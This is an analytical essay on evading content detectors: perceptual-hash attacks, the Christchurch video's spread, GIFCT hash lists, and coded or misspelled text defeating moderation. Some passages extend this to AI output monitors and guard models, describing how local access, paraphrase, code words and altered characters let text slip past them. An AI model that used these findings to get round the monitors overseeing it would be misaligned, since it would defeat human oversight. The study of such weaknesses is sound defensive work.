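Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2021), in *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, tested PDQ and four simpler hashes, but not PhotoDNA or NeuralHash. They assumed an evader who doesn't know how the hash works but knows the matching threshold and can get the hash value of any number of pictures. For each hash, they altered 1,000 pictures from ImageNet and repeated the experiment ten times with fresh samples. Every altered picture moved beyond the threshold except one, which was in a test of one of the simpler hashes.

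Jain and colleagues set PDQ's threshold at 70, 85 and 90 bits, all much looser than the 31 that Meta recommends. This makes the result stronger, because a copy that differs from the original by more than 70 bits also escapes a threshold of 31. A looser threshold wouldn't have been a practical defence. They estimated that, with a list of 100,000 images, PDQ would wrongly flag about a million of the 4.5 billion pictures people shared on WhatsApp each day in 2017 at 70 bits, and 1.6 billion at 90 bits.

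They also considered a rule like Apple's. In their model, every user uploads 1,000 pictures. Innocent users' pictures include no abuse images, while offenders' include 100, all altered to evade the hash. An altered abuse image matched the list about as often as an innocent picture did, so the two kinds of user were about equally likely to reach any given number of matches, and counting matches couldn't tell them apart.

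Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024) argued in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* that such studies had tested the hashes unfairly. An evader with no limits may always succeed, so they thought a useful test should limit the number of queries and the damage to the picture, and require the hash to change substantially. They tested PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash on 100 ImageNet pictures, allowing up to 5,000 queries per picture. Their best attack on PDQ worked on 1% of the pictures. They concluded that all three hashes were notably robust.

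The two PDQ results differ partly because the groups allowed different amounts of distortion. Both measured it on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Madden and colleagues rejected any altered picture whose typical change per pixel reached 0.1, but Jain and colleagues had no such cutoff. At the loosest PDQ threshold Jain and colleagues used, 73.4% of their pictures had a typical change below 0.1.

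The definition of success doesn't explain the remaining gap between 73% and 1%. Madden and colleagues required 30% of the bits to change, about 77 of PDQ's 256, while Jain and colleagues reached 73% under a harder requirement of more than 90. The remaining explanations are the methods and the number of look-ups allowed. Madden and colleagues put the earlier limit at up to 8 million look-ups, but Jain and colleagues say that a few hundred rounds out of a possible 10,000 were usually enough. That works out at a few hundred thousand look-ups for most pictures, still dozens of times more than 5,000.

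A limit of 5,000 look-ups is generous for a person trying pictures against a platform's server, especially since Madden and colleagues let the evader see the full code each time. It is much too low for a person who can run the hash on their own computer, where nobody counts the look-ups. Madden and colleagues mention that the available hashing programs were slow and limited how many look-ups they could run, so the figure partly reflects computing constraints and shouldn't be read as an estimate of what a determined evader would do.

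### Testing the 1%

Madden and colleagues chose the 30% criterion because earlier research had found that the hashes of most pairs of different pictures differ by more than that. The criterion tests whether an altered copy's hash differs from the original's as much as an unrelated picture's would. Evading a match takes a much smaller difference, since at Meta's recommended threshold a PDQ hash has to differ in only 32 of its 256 bits, or 12.5%.

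Their appendix gives results for other criteria. The table shows the success rate of whichever method did best in each case, under the same limits on look-ups and distortion.

| Share of bits that had to change | PhotoDNA | PDQ | NeuralHash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 64% | 99% |
| 20% | 100% | 10% | 77% |
| 30% | 92% | 1% | 28% |
| 40% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

The requirement for PDQ lies between the first two rows, so the success rate against the recommended threshold should be between 10% and 64%. PDQ held up better than the other two hashes, but a patient evader can still beat it with at least one picture in ten, so it isn't as robust as a platform would want.

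The distortion limit also matters. In Madden and colleagues' illustrated example, the PDQ versions that changed 20% and 30% of the bits had distortions of 0.11 and 0.14, so both count as failures under a limit of 0.1. Some limit is necessary, since a picture of pure noise would evade any hash. But people who share banned pictures may accept visible damage if they can still make out the content, and nobody has shown that their tolerance ends at 0.1.

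PhotoDNA's 92% seems to contradict the claim that all three hashes are robust, and in the appendix Madden and colleagues apply that description only to PDQ and NeuralHash. However, the 92% has a problem of its own. They counted changed bits, whereas the research that recommends thresholds for PhotoDNA compares codes as 144 numbers. A small change in a number can flip many bits. In binary, 127 is 01111111 and 128 is 10000000, so a step of one can change all eight. If every number in a code moved by 3, about 37% of the bits would flip on average, yet the distance would be only

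√(144 × 3²) = 36,

well inside the recommended thresholds of 150 to 175. A picture could count as a successful evasion in this test and still match on a real platform. Better evidence that people can evade PhotoDNA comes from the work of Prokos and colleagues, who measured distances between the numbers themselves.

Madden and colleagues also proposed flipping some of a code's bits at random, so that an evader learns less from each look-up. With 10% of the bits flipped, the best success rate for evasion fell from 92% to 27% against PhotoDNA and from 28% to 2% against NeuralHash. The benefit for PhotoDNA largely disappeared under easier criteria, with evasion still succeeding on 99% of pictures when only 20% of the bits had to change. Against PDQ, the defence reduced evasion to zero under every criterion they tried.

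The defence makes ordinary copies harder to match, and the impressive-looking PDQ result doesn't account for this. Flipping 10% of PDQ's bits would put even an untouched copy of a listed picture about 26 bits from its entry. A threshold of 31 would leave room for about five more bits of change from compression or resizing. A platform would have to accept more missed copies or raise the threshold, which would bring more false positives. It would also have to keep the hashing software on its own servers, because a user who had the software could run it without the random flips.

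### What a robustness figure has to state

The two PDQ results are compatible because they assume different conditions. With 5,000 look-ups and the distortion limit, an evader should beat the recommended threshold on 10% to 64% of pictures. With no practical limit on look-ups and some tolerance for visible changes, the evader succeeds on nearly all of them. Most people who upload pictures to a platform that matches on its servers can't see the codes at all, so neither figure applies to them. Their success rate is probably lower, but none of these studies measured it.

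Anyone claiming that a detector is robust therefore needs to specify what the evader could see, how many tries they had, how much they could change the content and what counted as success. Changing any one of these conditions can raise the same hash's failure rate from 1% to 64% or more. The real situation that the conditions are meant to represent also matters, since a number of tries that is high for an attack on a server may be easy to reach on a laptop.

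Readers need the same details to judge a report that testers failed to break an AI classifier. An output monitor on a developer's servers resembles PhotoDNA before the leak. Outsiders can't examine it, and they usually see only whether an answer came through. If the developer publishes the monitor's software, or people can run a close copy of it themselves, an evader is more like an iPhone owner with NeuralHash.

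Permitted distortion is harder to define for text than for images. Researchers can measure how much an image's pixels have changed and set a limit, even if they disagree about what the limit should be. No similar measure shows whether a reworded set of instructions is still usable, so a person or another model has to judge that.

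## The Christchurch video and shared lists of terrorist content

The PDQ and NeuralHash experiments tested altered pictures one at a time, so they can't show how well copy-matching works when huge numbers of people share a banned video, only some of whom are trying to evade the filter. Facebook published figures for one such video. On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack live on Facebook.

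### What Facebook counted

The live broadcast drew fewer than 200 views, and the video had about 4,000 in total before Facebook removed it, according to *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* by Guy Rosen, Facebook's head of product management. Nobody reported the video while it was live. Before Facebook knew about it, someone on the message board 8chan had linked to a copy on a file-sharing site, and the company believes the video spread from there.

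In the first 24 hours Facebook blocked more than 1.2 million copies as people tried to upload them. It removed about 300,000 more after they had appeared on the site. Of the copies it found, the share that had passed the upload check was therefore about

300,000 / (1,200,000 + 300,000) = 20%.

The 20% figure is closer to a minimum than to an estimate, because its numerator and denominator both leave out copies that Facebook never found. If there were U of these, the true share was (300,000 + U) / (1,500,000 + U). That would be 25% with 100,000 unfound copies and a third with 300,000.

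It is also a poor measure of how robust the hash was. Facebook was adding versions to its list as it found them, so a copy posted before its version was listed would have passed however good the matching was. Conversely, a person who tried to upload the same blocked file ten times may have added ten to the 1.2 million. Hourly figures would help separate these effects, but Rosen gives only totals for the day.

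Facebook also found more than 800 visually distinct variants of the video. That averages nearly 1,900 copies each, though the distribution was probably very uneven. One popular version that wasn't yet on the list could have accounted for thousands of the copies that got through.

### Deliberate and innocent variants

Rosen attributes the variants to two groups. A core group worked together to keep uploading versions edited to defeat detection. A broader group unintentionally made the video harder to match. Some filmed a television or computer screen with a phone and sent the result to a friend, and others recorded their own screens. Websites re-cut and re-recorded the footage in various formats to attract traffic, and television channels broadcast parts of it.

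Even the copy on 8chan seems to have been a by-product of this kind. Many of the later videos showed the same browser bookmarks toolbar as the 8chan material, captured when somebody recorded a screen. Innocent changes can also be large. For example, recording a television with a phone alters far more of the picture than saving a file at lower quality does.

Facebook didn't say how many of the 800 variants, or of the 300,000 copies that got through, came from each group. The split matters because the two groups call for different defences. People who altered the video innocently weren't reacting to the filter, so a hash that tolerates screen recordings better would catch more of their copies and keep catching them. Someone who is trying to evade the filter can see that an upload has failed and try something else. Each upload gives them information about what the detector catches, and a large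 group can share what it learns.

The innocent group may explain why this video was harder to match than earlier terrorist material. Rosen notes that official propaganda from groups such as Islamic State went to a committed following, and that news organisations and ordinary users didn't rebroadcast it. Just Security's *Sizing Up Facebook's New Disclosures About the Christchurch Shooting* suggests that jihadist groups may also have kept tighter control of their brand. The article adds that modified copies of the Christchurch video came back from other platforms after Facebook had largely cleared its own site.

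### Why the classifier missed the original

Copy-matching could not catch the live broadcast because there was no earlier copy to match. Facebook also had classifiers meant to recognise violence in new video, but they didn't flag the broadcast. Rosen says this was because such classifiers need many thousands of examples to learn from, and attacks filmed from the attacker's point of view are rare. He also points out that the footage resembles livestreams of shooting games, which are common and harmless.

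More examples would not solve the second problem. Facebook had millions of live broadcasts a day, and Rosen warns that if its systems flagged thousands of game streams, reviewers could miss a broadcast of real violence.

Companies that monitor AI models for rare kinds of misconduct have the same shortage of real examples. They can generate artificial ones, which is easier with text than with footage of an attack, but the monitor's performance then depends on how closely those examples resemble real misconduct.

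### Matching the soundtrack

Facebook's most useful improvisation was to apply an experimental audio-matching tool, which found videos that had the same soundtrack but had changed too much visually for Facebook's systems to recognise. Filming a television at an angle, for example, distorts every frame but may leave the sound fairly intact.

A second signal helps to the extent that it catches copies the first one misses. If the picture check misses 20% of copies and the sound check catches half of those, 10% get past both. The result depends on the sound check's success rate on copies the picture check missed, which may be well below its average because some edits affect both checks. Rosen doesn't say how many copies the audio tool recovered, so the real numbers can't be calculated. AI monitors that check a model's actions as well as its written reasoning are based on the same idea.

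Some later edits changed the video much more than a screen recording does. The US civil rights group SPLC found at least 15,000 examples of video from three mass shootings over five years, including versions that users had edited into video games, turned into mashups or used as soundtracks to other content. When only the sound remains, audio matching may be the only kind that can work. For a mashup, someone also has to decide whether it is still the banned video, which can't be determined from the distance between two codes.

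### Six months and a year later

Solon (2019), in *Six months after Christchurch shootings, videos of attack are still on Facebook*, reported that NBC News had seen more than a dozen copies of the video on the site, many of which had been there since the week of the attack. Eric Feinberg, whose company discovered them, said his software had identified 300 to 400 versions on Facebook and Instagram over the six months. By then Facebook's database held more than 900 visually distinct versions. After NBC News sent Facebook links to two of the videos, Facebook removed them and added them to the database.

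Facebook had automatically covered some of these copies with a warning about violent or graphic content. One of its systems had therefore detected that the videos were violent, even though its matching had not identified them as the video it had banned outright. The system behind the warnings may have been quite different from the classifier that missed the live broadcast, but at least for these copies, judging the content worked better than matching it.

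VICE News' *The Christchurch Terror Attack Video Is Still Spreading on Facebook* reports that Facebook had taken down at least 3 million more posts by the end of September 2019. *A Year Later, Christchurch Attack Videos Still on Facebook*, by the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, gives a consistent total of 4.5 million items related to the attack. In March 2020 the group found eight copies of the video, all apparently online since shortly after the shooting. Some looked like recordings of another screen, others had added music, and at least one was sped up.

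Dividing eight by 4.5 million wouldn't give a miss rate, because the eight are only the copies the researchers found, and nobody knows how many a complete search would have turned up. It is also unclear why these copies survived. They may have differed too much from every listed version, or Facebook may not have checked old posts against entries it added later.

### The shared list

After the attack, the companies also pooled hashes of the video through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT). Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube launched GIFCT in 2017, and it is now an independent non-profit. It had 39 members at the end of 2025, according to its *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026). Seven had joined that year, including the AI developer Anthropic, while X (formerly Twitter) had left.

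When a member finds terrorist or violent extremist content on its own service, it computes a hash of the content. If the content fits GIFCT's shared definitions, the hash goes on the list with labels describing the content, but without user data. GIFCT can also create hashes for the list. Other members that use the list can then compare uploads with it. Each company decides under its own rules what to do about a match, so removal isn't automatic.

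At first the list covered only images and videos from organisations under United Nations sanctions against al-Qaeda and Islamic State. In 2019 GIFCT extended it to attackers' livestreams and recordings of their violence, and after a 2021 review it added attackers' manifestos and branded propaganda documents. About 92% of the hashes now carry a label for the type of behaviour. Of these labels, 76% are for glorification of terrorist acts, 16% for graphic violence, 6% for recruitment and instruction, and 2% for imminent threats.

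At the end of 2025 the list held about 2.4 million hashes of about 408,000 distinct items (329,000 images, 79,000 videos and 200 texts), or nearly six hashes per item. Members added about 123,500 hashes during 2025, but GIFCT's *Annual and Transparency Report 2024* (2025) had already given the number of distinct items as 408,000. Members may have mostly added new versions of items already on the list, or GIFCT may have carried over the old figure.

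The Christchurch label covers 90,772 hashes, roughly a hundred for each of the 900 versions that Facebook had counted by September 2019. Only the label for a 2022 killing in Udaipur, India, covers more. Files that look the same to a viewer can have different hashes, so these figures don't imply tens of thousands of visibly different videos. But they suggest how much record-keeping one widely copied video can create for a system that lists versions.

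A shared list also helps only if companies use it well. Telegram told Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, that it matched uploads against terrorist material it had removed before, but not against outside databases. eSafety also reported that Google looked only for exact copies of such material on YouTube. The regulator's *Addendum to transparency report and key findings* (2025) later amended Google's answers on hash-matching, so the original description is not safe to rely on.

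### When the list is wrong

NCMEC has its own analysts check every entry, whereas GIFCT relies more on its members' judgement. GIFCT members can comment on each other's entries, but only about 2% of hashes have any comments, most of which agree with the entry. A member may withdraw a hash after such feedback, after its own review, or because the context has changed. It may also do so because it no longer keeps the original file and so can't check whether the entry was right.

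Terrorist content is harder to judge than child abuse images because the same footage can be propaganda in one post and evidence or news in another. Some people shared the Christchurch video to denounce it. Facebook avoided having to tell the difference by banning every copy, including extracts in news reports. YouTube, which at times received a copy every second, suspended human review of the items its software flagged, according to Just Security's *Scramble to Erase New Zealand Attack Videos Exposes Pitfalls Too*. Just Security's *Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism's 'Transparency Report' Raises More Questions* reports that YouTube's chief product officer acknowledged that this also caught legitimate material. That article calls for independent audits of the shared list's error rates. Members' feedback on the hashes is no substitute for an audit, because the 2% they chose to comment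 on may not be typical.

A case at Meta, Facebook's parent company, shows more clearly what one bad entry can do. In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon of the national police crest in which three officers beat a person lying on the ground. Sixteen months later, when the post had three views, Meta removed it because it matched an image in one of the company's Media Matching Service banks, which are lists of hashed content. A reviewer had wrongly put the cartoon in a bank meant for criminal organisations.

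The Oversight Board reviews Meta's moderation decisions and can overturn them. Its *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) reports that 215 users had appealed against removals of the cartoon and 210 had won, a success rate of 98%, but the bank still matched the cartoon. The appeals had set off an automatic alert to Meta's engineers, but when the Board raised the case a month later, nobody at Meta had reviewed the entry and removed it. Meta then reversed the remaining removals too, but barred the Board from publishing how many there had been.

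The matching software correctly found copies of a listed picture, and human reviewers reached the right answer in 210 of 215 appeals. But each of those 210 decisions restored one post and left in place the entry that had caused the removal. As a safeguard, Meta already required two reviewers to agree before an image went into this kind of bank.

Meta said in its response, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, that it expected more of its teams to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker". This would suspend matching for an item after a small number of successful appeals, until someone had looked at it again. It sounds like the right remedy, and with 210 successful appeals it should have stopped the cartoon's removal early. But it depends on people appealing, and someone whose old comment had three views may not bother. The Board had asked Meta to publish error rates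 for its banks by type of content. Meta declined because it said figures for one part of a larger system could mislead.

Meta's bank was probably internal. The US digital rights group CDT (2022) told the Board that it was unclear whether such banks included GIFCT's hashes. A mistaken entry can cause more wrong removals on a list that many companies share. A reviewer who misjudges a single post causes one wrong removal, but if the reviewer adds that post to a shared list, every service that acts on the entry without checking will wrongly remove all matching uploads. Loosening the matching threshold to catch more variants of terrorist videos would also catch more variants of the cartoon.

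Running one classifier over every conversation with an AI model carries a similar risk. If the classifier has learned to treat some harmless kind of request as dangerous, it will flag those requests wherever they occur, and correcting individual cases on appeal won't change what it has learned.

### Variants made with generative AI

In 2019, people had to edit the Christchurch video themselves. Tech Against Terrorism's *Terrorist Use of Generative AI* warns that someone could now generate thousands of altered versions of a single image or video to get around hash-matching, or rework old propaganda so that it no longer matches its entry in a shared list. The organisation examined 5,000 pieces of AI-generated content from terrorist and extremist spaces. These show that people in those spaces use the tools, but not that they were mass-producing altered versions to avoid matching.

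Official accounts have become more definite since then, though they still lack numbers. Europol, the EU's police agency, had already described AI-made propaganda and hate speech as reaching "unprecedented levels", according to ThreatBeat's *Europol warns of online cult communities*. Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026) describes extremists using image, audio and video generators in 2025 to create and edit propaganda. Much of the AI-generated material was hate speech or otherwise objectionable but legal content, which a list of terrorist material wouldn't cover.

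Europol also found that users regularly modified branded propaganda to spread it more widely, and that some preferred material made by other users because it is harder to detect and remove than official releases. This weakens the contrast Rosen drew in 2019 between the Christchurch video and official jihadist material. In one case from November 2025, Spanish police arrested a woman on suspicion of incorporating official jihadist propaganda into her own productions. Europol doesn't say that she used AI, and she could have done this with ordinary editing software.

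Some evidence suggests that AI has not changed the scale of the problem much so far. Wells (2025), in *Mapping Terrorist AI Use*, judged extremists' use of generative AI to be mostly ad hoc and experimental, and saw little evidence of a surge in terrorist material online. He cites an analysis of British far-right groups and personalities on X that found AI-generated content in about 2% of posts between January and May 2025. A 2% share could still be "unprecedented" if use was growing from almost nothing.

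Neither Europol nor Wells measured how often an AI-made variant gets past a hash list. Audio may also be a weak point, since Europol considers extremist content on audio-sharing services particularly hard to detect. GIFCT planned for a working group to look at audio analysis in 2026, seven years after Facebook first tried it on the Christchurch video.

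## Altered spelling and coded words in text moderation

GIFCT's shared list covers hundreds of thousands of images and videos but only about 200 texts. Most abusive writing isn't a copy of a known document, so a platform has little to match it against. Platforms instead restrict certain words and tags and run classifiers that score each new post. People get around both by changing how they write. Instagram has had this problem since 2012, when it restricted tags popular in communities that promote eating disorders.

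### Instagram's restricted tags

Pro-eating disorder communities treat disordered eating as a way of life rather than a threat to health. Instagram blocked searches for some of their tags and added a warning before the results for others. Chancellor, Pater and colleagues (2016), in *Instagram Content Moderation and Lexical Variation in Pro-Eating Disorder Communities*, studied the aftermath using 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014. They searched the posts' tags for altered spellings of 17 restricted tags, then compared posts under the variants with posts under the originals.

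Users had created about 40 variants of each of the 17 tags on average, and the variants became more complex over time. For example, if "#custard" were restricted, people might first double a letter and later change two or three letters at once. Instagram's search box made the new spellings easier to find by showing similar terms to anyone who typed in a tag.

Engagement was 15–30% higher under the variant spellings than under the originals. Posts under the variants also mentioned self-harm, loneliness and suicidal thoughts more often than posts in the wider community, according to *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016), an announcement from Georgia Tech, the researchers' university.

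The full headline of that announcement includes the claim that banning words "makes it worse", which the comparison can't establish. The people who learned the new tags were probably the most committed members, and often the most unwell. Suppose 1,000 posts averaged 10 likes each before a ban. If the ban drives away the less involved half, and the remaining 500 posts average 12.5 likes, engagement per post rises by 25% while total engagement falls by more than a third. Chancellor and colleagues found the communities still active and thriving, so the restrictions hadn't dispersed them. It is harder to say whether the restrictions reduced the number of people who saw the material.

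### Misspelling, rewording and code

Suppose a cookery forum bans any mention of custard. A member could misspell the word, write about "the yellow sauce that goes on apple crumble", or agree with friends that "Tuesday" will mean custard. All three get past a filter that looks for the exact word, but each needs a different remedy.

The forum can undo many misspellings by normalising the text, which means rewriting it in a standard form before checking it. The software might turn look-alike symbols into ordinary letters, remove punctuation from inside words and collapse repeated letters. It could then compare each word with the banned list and allow for small differences. Storing every variant separately soon becomes impractical. If a missing, extra, changed or swapped letter counts as one edit, then a word of seven different letters has

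7 + 201 + 175 + 6 = 389

variants one edit away, and tens of thousands at two edits.

Unfortunately, the 389 include "mustard", so allowing for small differences involves the same trade-off as setting PDQ's matching threshold. A model that uses the rest of the sentence can often identify the word the writer meant. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025) introduces a dataset that pairs disguised Korean text with the plain version, to train such models to restore the plain text.

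Normalisation doesn't catch "the yellow sauce" because a paraphrase has no altered word to restore. Catching it takes some knowledge of what custard is. "Tuesday" is harder still because it is a private code. A moderator has to know what this particular group means by it, as well as the language, and the group may later change the meaning.

### Perspective from 2017 to 2026

Perspective, a free service that Google and its subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017, scores how likely a comment is to seem rude enough to drive people out of a discussion. Soon after the launch, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues made small changes to the spelling or punctuation of the offensive words in nine insulting phrases from Perspective's demonstration website (*Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, 2017). The average score fell from 85% to 14%, although readers would still have understood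 the insults.

They also inserted "not" into the original phrases, so that "it's stupid and wrong" became "it's not stupid and wrong". The average score fell only to 76%. Together, the two tests suggest that Perspective responded largely to particular words, since it missed insults when those words were spelled differently and flagged harmless sentences that contained them.

The test used only nine phrases and favoured the evader, who could see the exact score and keep trying until a change worked. Random misspellings were less effective. But a change that worked in one phrase usually worked in others, so a person could find it once and reuse it.

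*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) tested Perspective on sentences written in advance, without searching for variants that would pass. Its 3,728 short test cases fall into 29 categories, five of which cover altered spelling. Perspective correctly flagged between 68% and 89% of the hateful sentences in those five, compared with 96% to 99% for plainly spelled statements of hatred or contempt. Google may have improved the model since 2017, but removing the trial and error would raise the figures even if it had not, as the dispute over PDQ showed for images. Perspective still handled negation poorly, correctly classifying only 4% of the sentences that rejected a hateful statement by negating it.

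These results are now mostly of historical interest because Jigsaw is closing Perspective, which was handling 500 million requests a day in 2021. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service. Jigsaw says that AI has advanced and that demand for a separate tool of this kind has fallen. It won't directly help users move to another service. Researchers have also relied on Perspective's scores to measure toxicity on platforms and in language model output, and *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons from the closure for that kind of measurement.

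### Altered characters in newer systems

Some recent moderation tools still have the weakness that Hosseini and colleagues found. Around the start of 2025, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, audited AutoMod, the streaming site Twitch's tool for filtering live chat. They set up private streams and sent it messages that only they could see. AutoMod caught all 50 of their offensive phrases in plain spelling, but as few as 4% after some small changes. It still recognised certain very common slurs under every change but one.

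AutoMod also depended on slurs to detect hate in messages with normal spelling. Shukla and colleagues took 110 hateful messages that contained no slurs and that AutoMod had missed. When they replaced the ordinary names of the targeted groups with slurs, AutoMod blocked every message.

General language models cope much better with bad spelling. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, asked seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, to identify false claims about COVID-19. They altered up to five words in each sentence, starting with those that mattered most to the verdict. When all five words were respelled as non-words, six of the seven models still caught most of the sentences. Fillies and colleagues attribute this to how familiar the usual substitutions are, which seems right, since models trained on internet text have seen many misspelled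 words and numbers standing in for letters.

Less familiar changes still cause some errors. Chinese characters are often built from smaller parts, and a writer can split a character into its parts or replace a part with a similar shape from another script. *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the verdicts of 12 models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on original and altered versions of the same texts. Two human readers, given the altered characters one at a time, identified 99% of them. The alterations increased the models' miss rate on harmful texts by 6.1 percentage points and the rate at which they wrongly flagged permitted texts by 4.7 points.

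That is a modest loss by the standards of 2017, but many individual verdicts changed. The models sorted texts into four categories, and they misclassified about a quarter of the altered texts whose originals they had classified correctly. Overall accuracy fell by only 5 points because other verdicts changed from wrong to right. Altering the words that made a text harmful caused more errors than altering the words around them. The rise in false positives suggests that the models were sometimes more likely to flag text because it looked odd, regardless of its meaning.

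A monitor built on a current language model should therefore catch most misspelled text, though it is more likely to miss text when the writing system or the alteration is unusual. Fully encoded text, in which no ordinary words remain, is a different test of the same models.

### Indirect wording

The evidence from platforms on paraphrase is less direct, because researchers have mostly collected hateful posts that avoid slurs and haven't reworded the same post. Recognising such posts takes much the same skill as recognising a paraphrase. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial moderation services in 2024. Perspective missed 21% of the toxic comments in a collection of mostly explicit ones, but 75% of the hateful sentences in a partly machine-written collection that avoided explicit language. Amazon's service missed 8% and 52%, respectively.

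Hartmann and colleagues also classified the reasons for a sample of the misses. Implicit hate accounted for 19–28% of them, depending on the service, and spelling variations for at most 3%. These figures are shares of the errors, so they depend on how many misspelled posts the datasets contained, and nobody had altered the posts to evade these services. They therefore don't show that the services were nearly immune to misspelling. AutoMod's 4% better indicates what can happen when someone alters posts to evade a service.

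Another 8–15% of the misses fell under "paraphrased target", where the writer avoided the usual name for a group. Some of these contained code words, names for groups that the services didn't recognise. The distinction matters because a service can catch a code word by adding it to a list, but it has to interpret text better to catch a new description of a group.

For the COVID-19 sentences, paraphrase fell between misspelling and coded words in how well it evaded detection. With five of the seven models, half the sentences escaped detection once 3.4 to 4.4 terms were reworded, depending on the model. The other two models still caught most sentences with five terms reworded. Pinneri and Louizos (2025) found in *Guarding the Meaning* that paraphrase could also mislead six guard models, which check AI answers. Training on paraphrases made the models' verdicts more consistent.

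### Code words and shared knowledge

Code words evaded detection with the fewest replacements. For six of the seven models, half the COVID-19 sentences went undetected after 1.7 to 2.7 replacements. Fillies and colleagues also asked the models to restore the original words. When a sentence contained a single code word, GPT-4o mini succeeded only 40% of the time.

But these misses are hard to interpret. The study used 20 base sentences, no human readers, and replacements chosen by the researchers. A real code word has a community that understands it. If nobody knows that "Tuesday" means custard, a sentence about pouring Tuesday on a crumble doesn't tell anyone to use custard, and a model that lets it through has hardly made an error. The experiment shows that models can't guess a code from one sentence, but it didn't test codes that thousands of people use and that may have appeared in the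 models' training data.

Fillies and colleagues approach this through common ground, a concept from the study of conversation that means the knowledge speakers share and rely on. The more knowledge a group shares, the further its members can move from ordinary wording and still understand each other. Someone trying to reach the general public has little common ground with the audience, so heavy disguise loses them readers. Fillies and colleagues conclude that moderators gain when they push harmful speakers towards stricter code, because the speakers then have to teach it to everyone they want to reach.

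For disinformation, which needs a large audience, that seems a sensible aim. The eating-disorder communities are a harder case because their members were writing mainly for each other and had strong reason to learn new tags. Losing casual readers protects them but doesn't help the people who stay, and in Chancellor and colleagues' data the posts under the variant tags were more worrying.

Coded language also changes over time. *Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media* (2018), an essay by a researcher who studies online eating disorder communities, reports that users were by then avoiding hashtags and other textual clues altogether. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes in-group words, images and sounds that change so quickly that a dataset from a few years ago would lack imagery that is common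 now. It also describes a cycle in which banning terms leads people to coin new ones, and then to rely on pictures and sound that a text filter doesn't cover.

A term's function can reverse over time. Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design* reports that a label people once added to posts to warn vulnerable readers away had become a signal that could attract users to eating-disorder content. A filter that treated the label as a sign of responsible posting would have been right at first but wrong later, even though neither the filter nor the spelling had changed.

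### The price of catching more

Updating a filter's vocabulary helps most when the new term has no other common use. Few innocent posts will contain an odd spelling that exists only to avoid a ban. But if a million posts a day contain an ordinary word like "Tuesday" and 1,000 of them use it as code, a filter that flags the word will be wrong 99.9% of the time. Moderators then need other evidence, such as the account's history or the surrounding conversation. AutoMod doesn't appear to use the conversation, since it blocked the same 35 of 100 hateful messages whether Shukla and colleagues sent them alone or mixed with harmless ones.

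Hosseini and colleagues suggested normalising spelling with a spell-checker before running the classifier, but warned that this could increase false alarms. The risk is especially high for people who write in a dialect, because software built around standard spelling may treat their words as errors and replace them. Commercial services already had trouble with dialect, which accounted for 5–7% of the errors at four of the five services and 1% at Google's in Hartmann and colleagues' sample of wrongly flagged posts. Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves without hostility, accounted for up to 10%.

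People who discuss harm to prevent it have a similar problem, since they often need to repeat the words they object to. Counter-speech made up 6–9% of the wrongly flagged posts in that sample. In the HateCheck tests, Perspective correctly passed only 16–18% of sentences that condemned hateful statements by quoting or referring to them, and 28% of sentences with reclaimed slurs.

Shukla and colleagues tested AutoMod on educational or empowering statements that GPT-4o had written around 20 sensitive phrases. Twitch's guidelines allow such uses when the intent is clear, but AutoMod blocked 89.5% of the statements at a middle setting and 98.5% at the strictest. A streamer can permit particular phrases, but that also permits them for people who mean harm. AutoMod also missed most slurs when they were misspelled in certain ways. Making it stricter would not fix it, because it was already blocking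 nearly all of the legitimate uses.

Better models reduce this conflict without removing it. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) tested GPT-5.1, Perspective and several open classifiers on tweets in a range of languages. In every language, fully automated moderation would have either removed many harmless posts or missed a substantial share of the hateful ones. However, the classifiers usually ranked hateful posts near the top, so platforms could use them to choose what human moderators read first, provided there are enough moderators. In a simulation using platforms' reported staffing levels, this kind of review prevented only about a quarter of people's exposure to hate speech.

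Some responses do less harm than removing posts when the software is wrong. The Georgia Tech team suggested leaving the eating-disorder tags searchable, with links to sources of help on the results page, and having the search box offer recovery-related terms. Someone who reaches such a page by mistake sees a link they don't need, which is much less harmful than losing a post about their own recovery.

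## Filters that compare a model's output with stored text

Twitch and Instagram filter posts largely by looking for banned words. Some AI products have a filter that works more like a hash list. It compares the model's output with stored text and blocks any matches. Developers built such filters mainly to stop models from repeating their training data, which may be private or under copyright. A related tool stores a model's own answers so that people can later check whether the model wrote an essay. Researchers have tested both on reworded text, and those tests are the closest AI counterpart to the tests on altered pictures.

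### How Copilot checks for copied code

GitHub Copilot is an AI assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. It learned from public code and sometimes reproduces it. In June 2022 GitHub added an option to block suggestions of 150 or more characters that match public code, according to GitHub's *Preview* (2022). Salva's *How GitHub Copilot handles data* explains that the filter removes spaces and tabs, compares the suggestion with an index of public code on GitHub and discards the suggestion if they match. About 1% of suggestions match, mostly when a programmer has just started a new file and the model has little context.

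GitHub refreshes the index only every few months, so new code may be missing from it. The index also doesn't cover private repositories or code published outside GitHub. Some Copilot products can't block matches and only show the user where the matching code came from.

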